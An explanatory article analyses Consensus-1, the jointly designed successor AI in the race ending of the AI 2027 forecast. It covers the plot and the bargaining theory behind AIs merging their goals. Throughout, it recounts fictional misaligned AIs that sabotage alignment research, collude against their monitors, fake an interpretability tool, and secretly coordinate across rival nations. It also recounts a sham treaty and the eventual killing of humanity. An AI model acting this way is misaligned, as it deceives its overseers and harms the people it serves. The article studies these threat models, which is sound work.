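# Consensus-1: the jointly built successor AI in the race ending of AI 2027

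## What happens in the race ending, from Agent-4 to the 2029 treaty

Consensus-1 is a fictional AI system that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe in *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month story. In one of the story's two endings, the United States and China have each come to depend on an AI far more capable than any human, and neither AI has the goals that its developers tried to give it. The two AIs propose a peace treaty under which Consensus-1, a successor they design together, will replace them both. The governments agree, and the public sees the treaty as the end of an arms race. But Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it, and about a year later it kills almost everyone.

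Five people wrote the scenario: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the group's drafts in a livelier style; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; and Romeo Dean, then finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. They published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo had founded after leaving OpenAI. They wrote the race ending first, repeatedly asking what would happen next and throwing away whole drafts. They then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario is a concrete guess, not a recommendation, and Kokotajlo and Lifland state in a footnote that they hope none of it happens.

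AI 2027 is named for the year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of superhuman AI. Their median forecasts were somewhat later, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put real progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the story's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%, though it counted the predicted Chinese mobilisation as a miss so far. It calculated that at 75% of the story's pace, an AI able to replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than in the story. In November, it titled its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

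*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a second AI Futures Project scenario on the same calendar, argues in its preface that much of its plot would run the same way in 2030 or 2035. The plot depends more on the speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing humans at everything. The same seems true of Consensus-1, because the treaty requires two superintelligences close enough in strength to bargain, whatever the year. If so, the missed prediction about China is a bigger problem for the scenario than the slower pace, although the AI Futures Project also found that the best Chinese models trail by about seven months, close to the six it had predicted.

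### Weights, compute, the Spec and alignment

The AIs in the story are very large neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, trillions of them in the later models. They hold everything the system has learned, so whoever copies them has the AI. Compute is the stock of AI chips, or the amount of calculation they can do, and it limits how large a model a company can train and how many copies it can run. Superintelligence means a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

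Alignment is the work of getting such a system to have the goals its developers intend. The fictional American company OpenBrain writes those goals down in a model specification, or Spec, and trains each model to follow it. A model that ends up with other goals is misaligned. Most of the plot depends on OpenBrain being unable to tell whether a model is misaligned. A model that behaves well may have adopted the Spec's goals, but it may also be following the Spec for now because that serves some other aim, have learned only to appear obedient, or behave well only in situations that resemble its training. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, could in principle show which of these is true, but OpenBrain's methods are not good enough.

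From March 2027, OpenBrain's models also think in long strings of numbers that humans cannot read, instead of writing out their reasoning in English. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that this matters a lot. They would expect a more optimistic story if the AIs that automate research still thought in mostly faithful English, because people would notice misalignment much more easily.

### The vote to keep Agent-4

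China's leading company, DeepCent, stays in the race partly because Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's model at the time, in February 2027. By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, compared with OpenBrain's fifth.

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year of work every week. AI 2027 treats the whole collective as one agent. The copies have no significant factions, and an individual copy does not care whether it is shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself and grow.

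Agent-4 becomes misaligned through ordinary training, which mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders could not tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks, advancing AI research, and gaining knowledge and influence, and it cares about humans roughly as much as most humans care about insects. AI 2027 labels this level of concern for humans a guess and says a real Agent-4 could quite plausibly care about people to some extent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave the particular goals in the story a probability of maybe 10% or 20%. Those goals are based on the idea that aims useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring resources, become ends in themselves during training. The treaty plot does not depend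 much on these particular goals, because two AIs could strike the same bargain with many other pairs of goals, as long as neither AI has the goals in its Spec.

OpenBrain finds inconclusive evidence of the problem. Its older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and finds that they get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes, which are crude detectors for certain kinds of thought inside the network, keep flagging deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. But the probes also give false alarms, and each anomaly has an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent system, but management hesitates because of DeepCent.

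In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. In the race ending, the committee hears both sides and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. A bit of retraining removes the warning signs but not their cause. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down instead.

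AI 2027 acknowledges that its account from about this point is a guess at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, and compares this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Everything about Consensus-1 comes after this point.

### Agent-5 and the pause that Washington refused

Agent-4's main job is now to build its replacement, Agent-5, and it faces the same problem its makers did, which is how to get a new AI to want what its designer wants. It can do most of this research in plain sight, because aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 looks almost the same as aligning it to the Spec. Agent-4 has more trouble deciding what goals to give Agent-5, because it does not know which of its own many conflicting drives are its real goals. It postpones the question and builds Agent-5 around a single aim, to "make the world safe for Agent-4". This means gathering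 power and resources and removing threats, so that Agent-4 can go on growing in whatever way it turns out to prefer.

Kokotajlo and Lifland stress in a note that Agent-4 and Agent-5 therefore have different goals. Agent-5 looks after Agent-4, which has not finished sorting out its own muddled goals. When Agent-5 later bargains with China, it is in effect acting on Agent-4's behalf.

Agent-4 reverse-engineers its own network and rewrites much of it as readable but enormously long computer code, so Agent-5 is something between a neural network and an ordinary program. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. The older models are still supposed to monitor it, but two of them are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with it. Agent-5 also supplies a fake interpretability tool that gives correct answers on every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

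In the same month, China's General Secretary offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty that pauses development. DeepCent has slipped to three months behind, and he understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could topple his government. Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him with their own case that the AIs are misaligned. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He nods, and the race continues. AI 2027 describes the following month, December 2027, as probably the last in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

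### The private agreement of 2028

By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's compute, and officials almost always accept its recommendations. Only another AI, DeepCent-2, really understands the situation. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, but it recognises Agent-5's behaviour as what it would do itself given the chance. *AI 2027* says the two "aren't trivially allies", because DeepCent-2's misaligned goals differ somewhat from Agent-5's, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

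AI 2027 covers the whole negotiation in one sentence and does not explain how the AIs communicate across the security of two hostile governments, or what each one promises. A box beside the passage sketches a technology that could make such a bargain hold, a jointly designed successor that replaces both AIs, so the public treaty of 2029 seems to carry out the private agreement of 2028. In August 2027, American intelligence agencies had worried that a rogue AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. Instead, the American AI allies itself with the adversary's AI without leaving its datacentre.

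Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises weapons within a few months that can resist them. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Top commanders overcome their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop. Both countries set up special economic zones where the usual rules do not apply and an AI acts as central planner, instructing human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

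Most of the new capacity goes into building more factories, and the rest goes to weapons and consumer goods. Whatever the generals intend, the arms race leaves the AIs with an industrial base that needs fewer and fewer people. AI 2027 never explicitly states that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 coordinate the scare. The order of events suggests that they do, but the weapons could also be insurance in case the private agreement fell through.

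### The 2029 treaty and what Consensus-1 is

In 2029 both countries are heavily armed. Their weapons include swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison infantry before anyone notices them. After "much AI-assisted debate", the two governments agree to end the arms build-up and use AI peacefully for the benefit of all humanity.

The two superintelligences propose the treaty's central provision, which is to replace them both with a "consensus" successor "programmed to desire the success and flourishing of both America and China" and of everyone else. The American and Chinese AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, under the slogan "trust, but verify". America then ceremoniously replaces all the chips that run Agent-5 while international monitors watch. China follows a similar procedure, according to a footnote.

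AI 2027 reveals immediately afterwards that the deal is a sham. The real compromise is between the misaligned AIs, which would rather settle than go to war. Consensus-1 inherits the "distorted values" of both, and no other AI is left to oppose it. Agent-5, the American AI, existed only to serve Agent-4, so half of Consensus-1's purpose goes back to drives that OpenBrain accidentally instilled in Agent-4 in 2027.

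The public treaty and the private agreement concern the same machine. Every visible step of the swap could go as promised, for every chip, and the treaty would still be a fraud because its description of Consensus-1's goals is false.

Consensus-1 waits unusually long by human standards before attacking humanity, because it cares a great deal about succeeding reliably and gains power with time. Life is pleasant for most people during the wait. Most diseases have cures, poverty ends, people whose work no longer matters live on a luxurious basic income, and alignment appears to be solved. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand onto land where people live. For about three months it builds around them. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently to almost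 everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors, and robots scan the brains of the dead and keep the copies.

For an event that decides the fate of the species, the treaty gets very little space in the story, and Kokotajlo and colleagues leave out much of what a treaty lawyer would ask about:

- Who inspects the design? International monitoring comes up only in connection with replacing the chips. Nobody apart from the two AIs seems to examine what Consensus-1 wants, and the authors do not identify the monitors or describe their tools.
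- What weight does each parent's set of goals get? The nearest thing to evidence comes from 2035, when the Earth's surface has become Agent-4's idea of utopia, covered in datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders. Agent-4's Chinese counterpart has a place in this utopia too, possibly with different drives, but Kokotajlo and Lifland skip the details because they "didn't seem important".
- How long does the swap take? The deal falls in 2029 and by late 2029 the plot has moved on to new factory zones around the world, so it must be less than a year. The race ending does not specify which chips go first or whether the two countries keep pace with each other (the slowdown ending, which has its own version of Consensus-1, is a little more forthcoming).
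- What happens to the weights of Agent-5 and DeepCent-2? Replacing every chip would not by itself delete a copy on a disk somewhere.

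## What a jointly designed successor is

A jointly designed successor is a new AI that two parties build to carry out a settlement between them and take over from both. The parties put the terms of the settlement into the new AI's goals, then give it their chips and everything those chips control. A party that later wants to break the deal has to fight the successor with the few resources it has left.

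An ordinary treaty leaves both signatories in place with their interests unchanged, so they have to keep watching each other for as long as it lasts. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a deal of this kind for the real world. It aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the proposal, each government would oversee the AI companies in its own territory, and all the members could check on one another. In the preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed ban on superintelligence, signatories would recognise that the treaty's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would have to check Consensus-1 too, but only while they design it and hand over to it.

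### Merging instead of trading

The idea is nearly 17 years older than AI 2027. In *trade or merge?*, a July 2008 message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that want to do the same. Companies can trade, but they then have to pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which avoids some of those costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise because an organisation's workers have interests of their own.

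AIs might be able to merge without the agency costs. Two of them could build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI would only need to verify during construction that the new AI will pursue the agreed goals. Dai thought this seemed much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, and suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

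The same message covers AIs that stay separate but all rewrite themselves to pursue one combined goal. Dai suspected this process could get stuck when only two AIs were left, because they would have no third party they could trust to check the rewriting. AI 2027 has two superintelligences, so building a third from scratch seems to fit the scenario better.

Scott Alexander described a similar merger in *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay quoted on LessWrong's *Values handshakes* page. In his example, an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an alien AI that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they can skip the war and rewrite themselves as a "child superintelligence" that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander later co-wrote AI 2027, so the resemblance to Consensus-1 is probably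 not a coincidence.

Alexander's merger has two advantages over dividing the universe between the two AIs. If some matter is better for paperclips and some for thumbtacks, the merged AI can use all of it efficiently without trading. It would also present a united front if a third party threatened it. Dividing the resources would leave two owners with different goals, and either could later decide that it wants the other's share.

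### Three versions of Consensus-1

The AI Futures Project has published three stories with a Consensus-1 in them, and the three machines differ more than the shared name suggests.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Early-2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both misaligned | Safer-4 (aligned) and DeepCent-2 (misaligned) | Elara-3 (mostly aligned), Agent-4 and Deep-2 (both misaligned) |
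| Purpose | Pursue a compromise between the designers' goals | Enforce a treaty, whatever later orders or retraining may demand | Enforce an arms-control treaty and a secret division of space |
| Shares | Unstated | Most of space to Safer-4, the rest to DeepCent-2 | 50% to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, 25% to Elara-3 |
| Fate of the designers | Consensus-1 replaces both | Replaced according to the plan, but apparently still around later | All three survive |
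| Humans who know the real terms | None | The White House | The top of the US government |

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain eventually builds Safer-4, a superintelligence that follows its makers' wishes. In July 2028, China's DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without Beijing's knowledge and admits, in an easily deniable form, that it cares nothing for China and would betray the Chinese population. The two AIs divide up space according to their relative power, by something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than a negotiation. DeepCent-2 would accept an American puppet government in China in return for a few extra percent of space. The AIs then write a decoy treaty for the public and design a single successor, Consensus-1, to enforce both the decoy and the real deal. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

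It is not entirely clear what this Consensus-1 replaces. In July, the plan is for both countries to replace their old AIs and chips with hardware that can run only Consensus-1. But in August, the factories are preparing chips that can run only "treaty-compliant AIs", in the plural. By 2029 people are taking advice from a descendant of Safer-4, and when the Chinese government falls around 2030, DeepCent-2 gets the blame. These details are easiest to reconcile if the parent AIs, or versions of them, keep running under rules they can no longer break. In that case, this Consensus-1 is more like a constitution than Alexander's child superintelligence.

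The early-2026 scenario goes further in that direction. Its Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips by the end of 2028 and then acts as an impartial arbiter while the parent AIs pursue their own goals, two of them by leaving for the stars. The AI Futures Project compares this arrangement to people who fear that their neighbours will rob them and so submit to a government stronger than any of them. Such a government needs only to know the rules, not to share its citizens' aims. Consensus-1 is therefore an institution for enforcing rules, and a successor only in that it takes over most of the computing power.

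The same scenario has two looser mergers, neither of which produces a jointly designed successor. In October 2027 Agent-4 and the Chinese AI Deep-1 form something like a merged company, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both spread through DeepCent's research operation. They build no new AI, and the partnership holds only because neither could seize power alone. Meanwhile two American companies merge and keep a single flagship model, Elara-3. The smaller company's shareholders get 40% of the merged company, but nobody blends the goals of the smaller company's AI into Elara-3.

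The scenario's main author was surprised to end up so close to the slowdown ending. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. But he acknowledges taking the idea from AI 2027, so his return to it is weak evidence that real AIs would arrive at the same solution.

### A compromise or a text

The box on Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* describes two possible designs. The new superintelligence could carry out a compromise between both parties' interests or, in an option mentioned only in brackets, always have to obey the treaty they agreed on. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect either design to be easy once someone has solved alignment for superintelligences, since a method that makes a superintelligence follow a Spec should also make it follow a treaty.

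Even if that is right, the two designs need different inputs. For a compromise, the parents have to describe what each wants, put both descriptions on a common scale and choose how much each counts. These inputs let the successor handle surprises. If it discovers a new source of energy in the year 3000, it can work out which use best serves the agreed mixture of goals.

With a treaty, the parents don't have to describe their goals. Each can read the draft and judge whether it likes the result, much as people sign contracts without being able to list everything they value. But the text has to define a breach in terms that will still make sense after centuries of technological change. It also needs an amendment procedure, because the slowdown ending's Consensus-1 puts the treaty above all later orders, presumably including orders from both parents to change it.

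A treaty also needs someone to benefit from it, and an AI that no longer exists can't use property rights to a thousand galaxies. The parent AIs survive and collect their shares in the early-2026 scenario, and they might in the slowdown ending, but Consensus-1 replaces both in the race ending. The treaty would then have to state what Consensus-1 should do with each parent's share, so the parents would still have to describe their goals. The two designs are therefore less interchangeable than the box suggests.

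### Why a 60–40 weighting is not a 60–40 split

The standard way to describe goals mathematically is with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. The agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and under uncertainty it picks the option with the highest expected number. Call the two parents' utility functions U₁ and U₂. The simplest way to combine them is to maximise a weighted sum,

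w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the first parent counts.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for this formula. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) applied it to two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to build a very powerful AI together, which is almost exactly the situation in AI 2027. A plan for such an AI is Pareto optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Critch proves that if the parties share the same beliefs about the world, a plan is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights.

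It is tempting to assume that a weight of 0.6 gets the first parent 60% of the resources, but this is usually wrong. Suppose there is one unit of resources, of which the first parent gets x and the second gets 1 − x. Suppose also that twice as many resources are exactly twice as good for each of them. Consensus-1 then maximises

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

which keeps rising until x = 1. The first parent gets everything and the second gets nothing. A weight of 0.51 would have the same effect, and with a weight of exactly 0.5 every possible split scores the same.

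Now suppose both parents have diminishing returns, with each one's payoff equal to the square root of the resources it gets. Consensus-1 maximises 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x), where x is the first parent's share. At the best split, moving a tiny amount in either direction gains nothing, which requires 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(1 − x). Squaring and rearranging gives x/(1 − x) = 2.25, so the first parent gets about 69% and the second about 31%.

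If returns diminish even faster and payoffs are logarithmic, the split is finally 60–40:

| Payoff from resources (weights 0.6 and 0.4) | First parent's share | Second parent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 0% |
| Square root | 69% | 31% |
| Logarithm | 60% | 40% |

Alexander's 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks doesn't follow from 60–40 weights. If one AI wants as many paperclips as possible, the other wants as many thumbtacks as possible, and all matter is equally good for making both, a successor that maximizes the weighted sum would make only paperclips. To get the mix, the two AIs would have to write it into the successor's goals.

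The shape of the goals therefore matters as much as the weights, but AI 2027 only hints at it. Agent-4 thinks about how much more it could learn and research if it directed the whole world's industry, so the value it places on resources sounds closer to linear than to logarithmic. If this is true of both parents, a Consensus-1 with fixed weights could end up serving only one of them.

Differences between resources would soften this, because maximizing a weighted sum gives each kind to whichever parent gets more out of it after weighting. In the slowdown ending, for example, Safer-4 cares a lot about Earth and DeepCent-2 hardly does, so DeepCent-2 would lose almost nothing by letting Safer-4 have it. The parents in the race ending have less to gain this way if both mainly want compute and research. But a scientific discovery might count as a success for both, as long as neither insists on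 having made it.

With linear payoffs, the possible outcomes for the two parties form a straight line, and no choice of weights can single out a point in the middle of it. The parents could also fix this directly by changing their utility functions very slightly so that the line curves, as Critch suggests. This would reduce their payoffs only a little and let them choose weights that give a particular split.

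### Fixing the scale and the fallback

Weights are also a problem because utility functions have no natural units. Multiplying every number in U₂ by ten leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but makes the second parent's preferences count ten times as much in the sum. Giving each parent half the weight therefore means nothing until they agree on how to compare a unit of one's satisfaction with a unit of the other's.

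John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, from 1950, avoids this. The parties choose the outcome that maximises

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the payoffs each would get if the talks failed. Multiplying U₂ and d₂ by ten makes the whole product ten times larger but doesn't change which outcome is best. The formula also protects both parties from a deal that is worse than no deal. A weighted sum does not. Critch points out that ignoring one party completely is still Pareto optimal, and lists the parties' fallback options among the things his own theorem leaves out.

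Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first parent had a 60% chance of winning a war and that the war would destroy a fifth of all resources. With linear payoffs, the parents' fallbacks are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Peace saves the remaining 0.2, which Nash's formula divides equally, so the parents end up with 58% and 42%.

Attitudes to risk also matter. Suppose that failed talks would leave both parties with nothing, and that the first party's payoff is linear in its share of the resources while the second's is the square root of its share. The second party is risk-averse: it likes a guaranteed quarter of the resources as much as a coin flip for all of them. Nash's formula gives it only a third. Similarly, in the early-2026 scenario, Elara-3 and the United States would probably win an all-out conflict but settle for 25% of space. The AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3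 hates the destruction a war would bring and would rather have a smaller slice than risk losing everything. The 50/25/25 split isn't derived from a formula, though, and the 2:1 ratio between Deep-2 and Agent-4 reflects Deep-2's greater compute and its standing with the Chinese government.

### Parents that disagree about the world

So far both parents have agreed on the facts. Critch's main result concerns parents that disagree. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake between them or give all of it to one of them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the robot's sensor will register the cake as red, while Bob is 90% sure it will register the cake as green.

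A robot that maximises a weighted sum with roughly equal weights splits the cake, and each gets 20. If they instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan because it is in effect a bet that each expects to win. Critch shows that no fixed weights can reproduce it.

Letting the weights change works instead. Each time the machine observes something, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to the observation. If Alice and Bob start out equal and the machine sees red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, which is enough for Alice to get the whole cake. The machine also has to use each party's own beliefs when it estimates what is good for that party. Over time, the party whose beliefs better predict the machine's observations gets more of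 what it wants.

For Consensus-1, this means a 60–40 weighting might only be the starting point. Suppose Agent-5 thinks cheap interstellar travel is possible and DeepCent-2 thinks it isn't. Both should want a successor that gives more weight to Agent-5's goals if travel turns out to be cheap and to DeepCent-2's if it doesn't. Dai's 2008 proposal would miss this gain because it averages the parents' beliefs as well as their goals. With equal weights, a robot built that way would cut the cake in half.

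It is hard to tell how much this matters for two superintelligences. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If two superintelligences shared all their evidence, they might disagree about little, and fixed weights would then be enough. But these two are adversaries, and Critch notes that a party may have reasons to misreport its beliefs or exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. It might also demand extra weight in exchange for information. A plain division of space gives up the bets, but it doesn't require either party to reveal its beliefs.

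### Whose goals go in

All of these formulas start from U₁ and U₂, but in the race ending it isn't obvious what U₁ is. The American negotiator is Agent-5, whose single goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. That goal can guide an AI that still has enemies. Once Consensus-1 has no rival, the world is about as safe for Agent-4 as it can get, and Agent-5's goal provides little guidance on what to do next. Consensus-1 then needs Agent-4's own preferences to decide.

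Those preferences are the drives that Agent-4 put off sorting out in 2027. *AI 2027* lists broad drives, such as gaining knowledge, and narrow ones, such as writing code that works, finding problems quickly and budgeting compute well. A utility function requires a consistent ranking of outcomes, which a set of conflicting drives may not supply. Dai saw this difficulty in 2008 and suggested that a mind might have to settle some philosophical questions before anyone could describe it as maximising anything.

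It isn't clear that Agent-4 ever separated its real goals from its accidental urges. By 2035 the Earth holds bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, that sit in something like offices all day and excitedly approve of everything Consensus-1 does. They exist because they satisfy some of Agent-4's drives. The wish for approval looks like a leftover from being graded by humans. If Agent-4 had sorted its goals carefully, one might expect it to have dropped this wish early, although that is a guess about a very alien mind.

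Human goals get no weight in the private agreement, but even the Consensus-1 promised in the public treaty would have needed a value for w. The Oversight Committee faces the same difficulty in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, when it considers rewriting Safer-3's Spec to balance everyone's interests. Its members ask whether "everyone" includes people outside America, whether each committee member's views should count equally, and what balancing interests means, but they mostly try to avoid answering.

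### Culp's objection: goals may not come out in one piece

This also assumes that the parents' goals are available to be combined. Gatlen Culp doubts this in his forum post *AI-2027 Response*, though he agrees with much of the scenario's technical timeline, allowing for delays of one to three years. He argues that Kokotajlo and colleagues underestimate how much an AI would fear being replaced by a misaligned successor, how hard it is for AIs to cooperate, and how many American companies would stay in the race. He gives probabilities for many of his claims and labels them as intuitions.

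He gives Agent-4 only a 7.4% chance of aligning its successor, Agent-5, well enough within a month, about the time it has in the story. If he is right, Agent-5's goals would differ somewhat from the ones Agent-4 intended, and Consensus-1 would inherit the mistakes.

Culp's objection to Consensus-1 itself is that a model's values are "fused together with its entire architecture", so nobody can simply extract them and install them in another model. To illustrate, he supposes that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so that doubling a model's size could make extraction orders of magnitude slower. He gives a 90.1% probability that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy. In the race ending, the AIs reach their agreement in 2028 and Consensus-1 takes over in 2029, so even if extraction is possible in principle,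 a delay of a few years would not fit the timeline. Culp thinks the AIs might prefer fighting to such a delay.

The objection is weaker for Agent-5 than for most AIs. Agent-5 is partly readable code and has only one goal, so anyone looking for that goal should know roughly where to find it. Its copies also live through about a century in the first half of 2028, which gives them more time for the work. But Agent-5's goal refers to Agent-4, so the hard part is extracting Agent-4's goals. AI 2027 doesn't describe a similar clean-up of DeepCent-2. If DeepCent-2's goals are still spread across an ordinary network, the Chinese side of the compromise is more likely to go wrong.

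In a world with many AIs and plenty of time, AIs with neatly separable goals could win out over the others because they can merge. That doesn't help much when there are only two AIs, and one of them came out of a rushed training programme in which nobody was selecting for separable goals.

AIs can also coordinate without extracting anyone's goals. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, considered AIs that have no explicit utility function to merge. His example is a company or country run by copies of a single AI. The copies avoid conflicts of interest only because they all serve the same person, so between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 this arrangement would require one of them to win.

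Culp's own alternative is a lottery to decide which AI survives. In his example, an open contest has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. They could instead agree to a lottery that gives Agent-5 an 80% chance of winning and DeepCent-2 a 20% chance, with the loser deleted. This would double each AI's chance of taking control, and neither would have to explain its goals. Culp admits that they would still need a way to ensure the loser is deleted.

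Whether the lottery is a good deal again depends on the shape of the goals. With linear payoffs, it is as good for both AIs as an 80–20 split. With square-root payoffs, Agent-5 would value a guaranteed 64% of the resources as much as the lottery, and DeepCent-2 would value a guaranteed 4% as much, so both could do better by sharing the remaining 32%. AIs with diminishing returns therefore lose the most by gambling, and they are also the AIs for which a weighted sum produces a sensible compromise.

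A successor that obeys a text avoids much of Culp's problem as long as its parents survive. "DeepCent-2 gets half of space" is a complete instruction even if nobody, including DeepCent-2, can write down what DeepCent-2 will do there. The designers still have to make Consensus-1 obey, which is a separate alignment problem, but they don't have to solve the extraction problem first. This is an advantage for the Consensus-1 of the early-2026 scenario, and probably for the one in the slowdown ending.

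In the race ending, where both parents disappear, the problem returns as soon as the treaty has to describe what each of them would have wanted. Consensus-1 could reduce the problem by keeping an archived copy of each parent and consulting it. The treaty would then only have to require Consensus-1 to do what the copy would approve of, without spelling out the copy's values. But DeepCent-2 would be giving up a share of the universe to whatever Agent-4 eventually decides it likes. It would also have to trust Consensus-1 to ask the copies fair questions and leave them unaltered.

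## Why two misaligned AIs would settle instead of fighting

A shared successor is worth designing only if both AIs prefer a deal to war. *AI 2027* gives their reason in one sentence: "they didn't want to have to fight each other."

A fuller argument needs four premises: a war would destroy things that both AIs want, each AI can seriously hurt the other, some division of the future is better for both than war, and neither AI would gain more by siding with humans. The second premise is the weakest, because Agent-5 is much stronger than DeepCent-2 and its lead keeps growing.

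### The range of acceptable deals

Political scientists have long asked why states fight, since war is expensive and both sides would be better off agreeing to the likely result in advance. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two people who can split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. The fight is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range.

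Suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and war would inflict losses of c₁ on A and c₂ on B, measured as fractions of what is at stake. A prefers any share above p − c₁ to war, and B prefers to settle as long as A's share is below p + c₂. If war would harm either side at all, there are shares between these two numbers that both sides prefer to war. This assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the stakes.

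Culp's made-up odds for an open contest are 50% for mutual destruction, 40% for an Agent-5 win and 10% for a DeepCent-2 win. If payoffs are linear, Agent-5 should accept any share above 40% and DeepCent-2 any share above 10%. Any deal that gives Agent-5 between 40% and 90% is therefore better for both than war.

| Way of dividing the future | Agent-5 | DeepCent-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 gets only what war is worth to it | 40% | 60% |
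| Equal division of what peace saves | 65% | 35% |
| Division in proportion to the chances of winning | 80% | 20% |
| DeepCent-2 gets only what war is worth to it | 90% | 10% |

Nash's bargaining formula gives a 65/35 split, while Culp's lottery gives one AI an 80% chance of taking everything and the other a 20% chance. Both rules sound fair, and each AI would presumably argue for the one that suits it.

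The size of the range depends heavily on how destructive the war would be. If Agent-5 is still four times as likely to win as DeepCent-2, but the chance of mutual destruction is d, then Agent-5's minimum share is 0.8(1 − d) and DeepCent-2's is 0.2(1 − d), which leaves d to bargain over. With a 10% chance of mutual destruction, Agent-5's share has to fall between 72% and 82%. With a 1% chance, it has to fall between 79.2% and 80.2%.

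Building Consensus-1 is also risky. If the successor has a probability e of being worthless to both parents, a settlement leaves 1 − e to share, while a war that destroys both AIs with probability d leaves 1 − d. A deal can then beat war for both AIs only if e is smaller than d. At Culp's figure of 50% for d, the AIs could tolerate a successor that fails almost half the time. If d were only 1%, they would need to be more than 99% sure that their design works. Culp suspects that the AIs might rather fight than accept the uncertainty of making a successor, and he would be right if the successor were more likely to fail than war were to destroy them both.

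### A lottery instead of a successor

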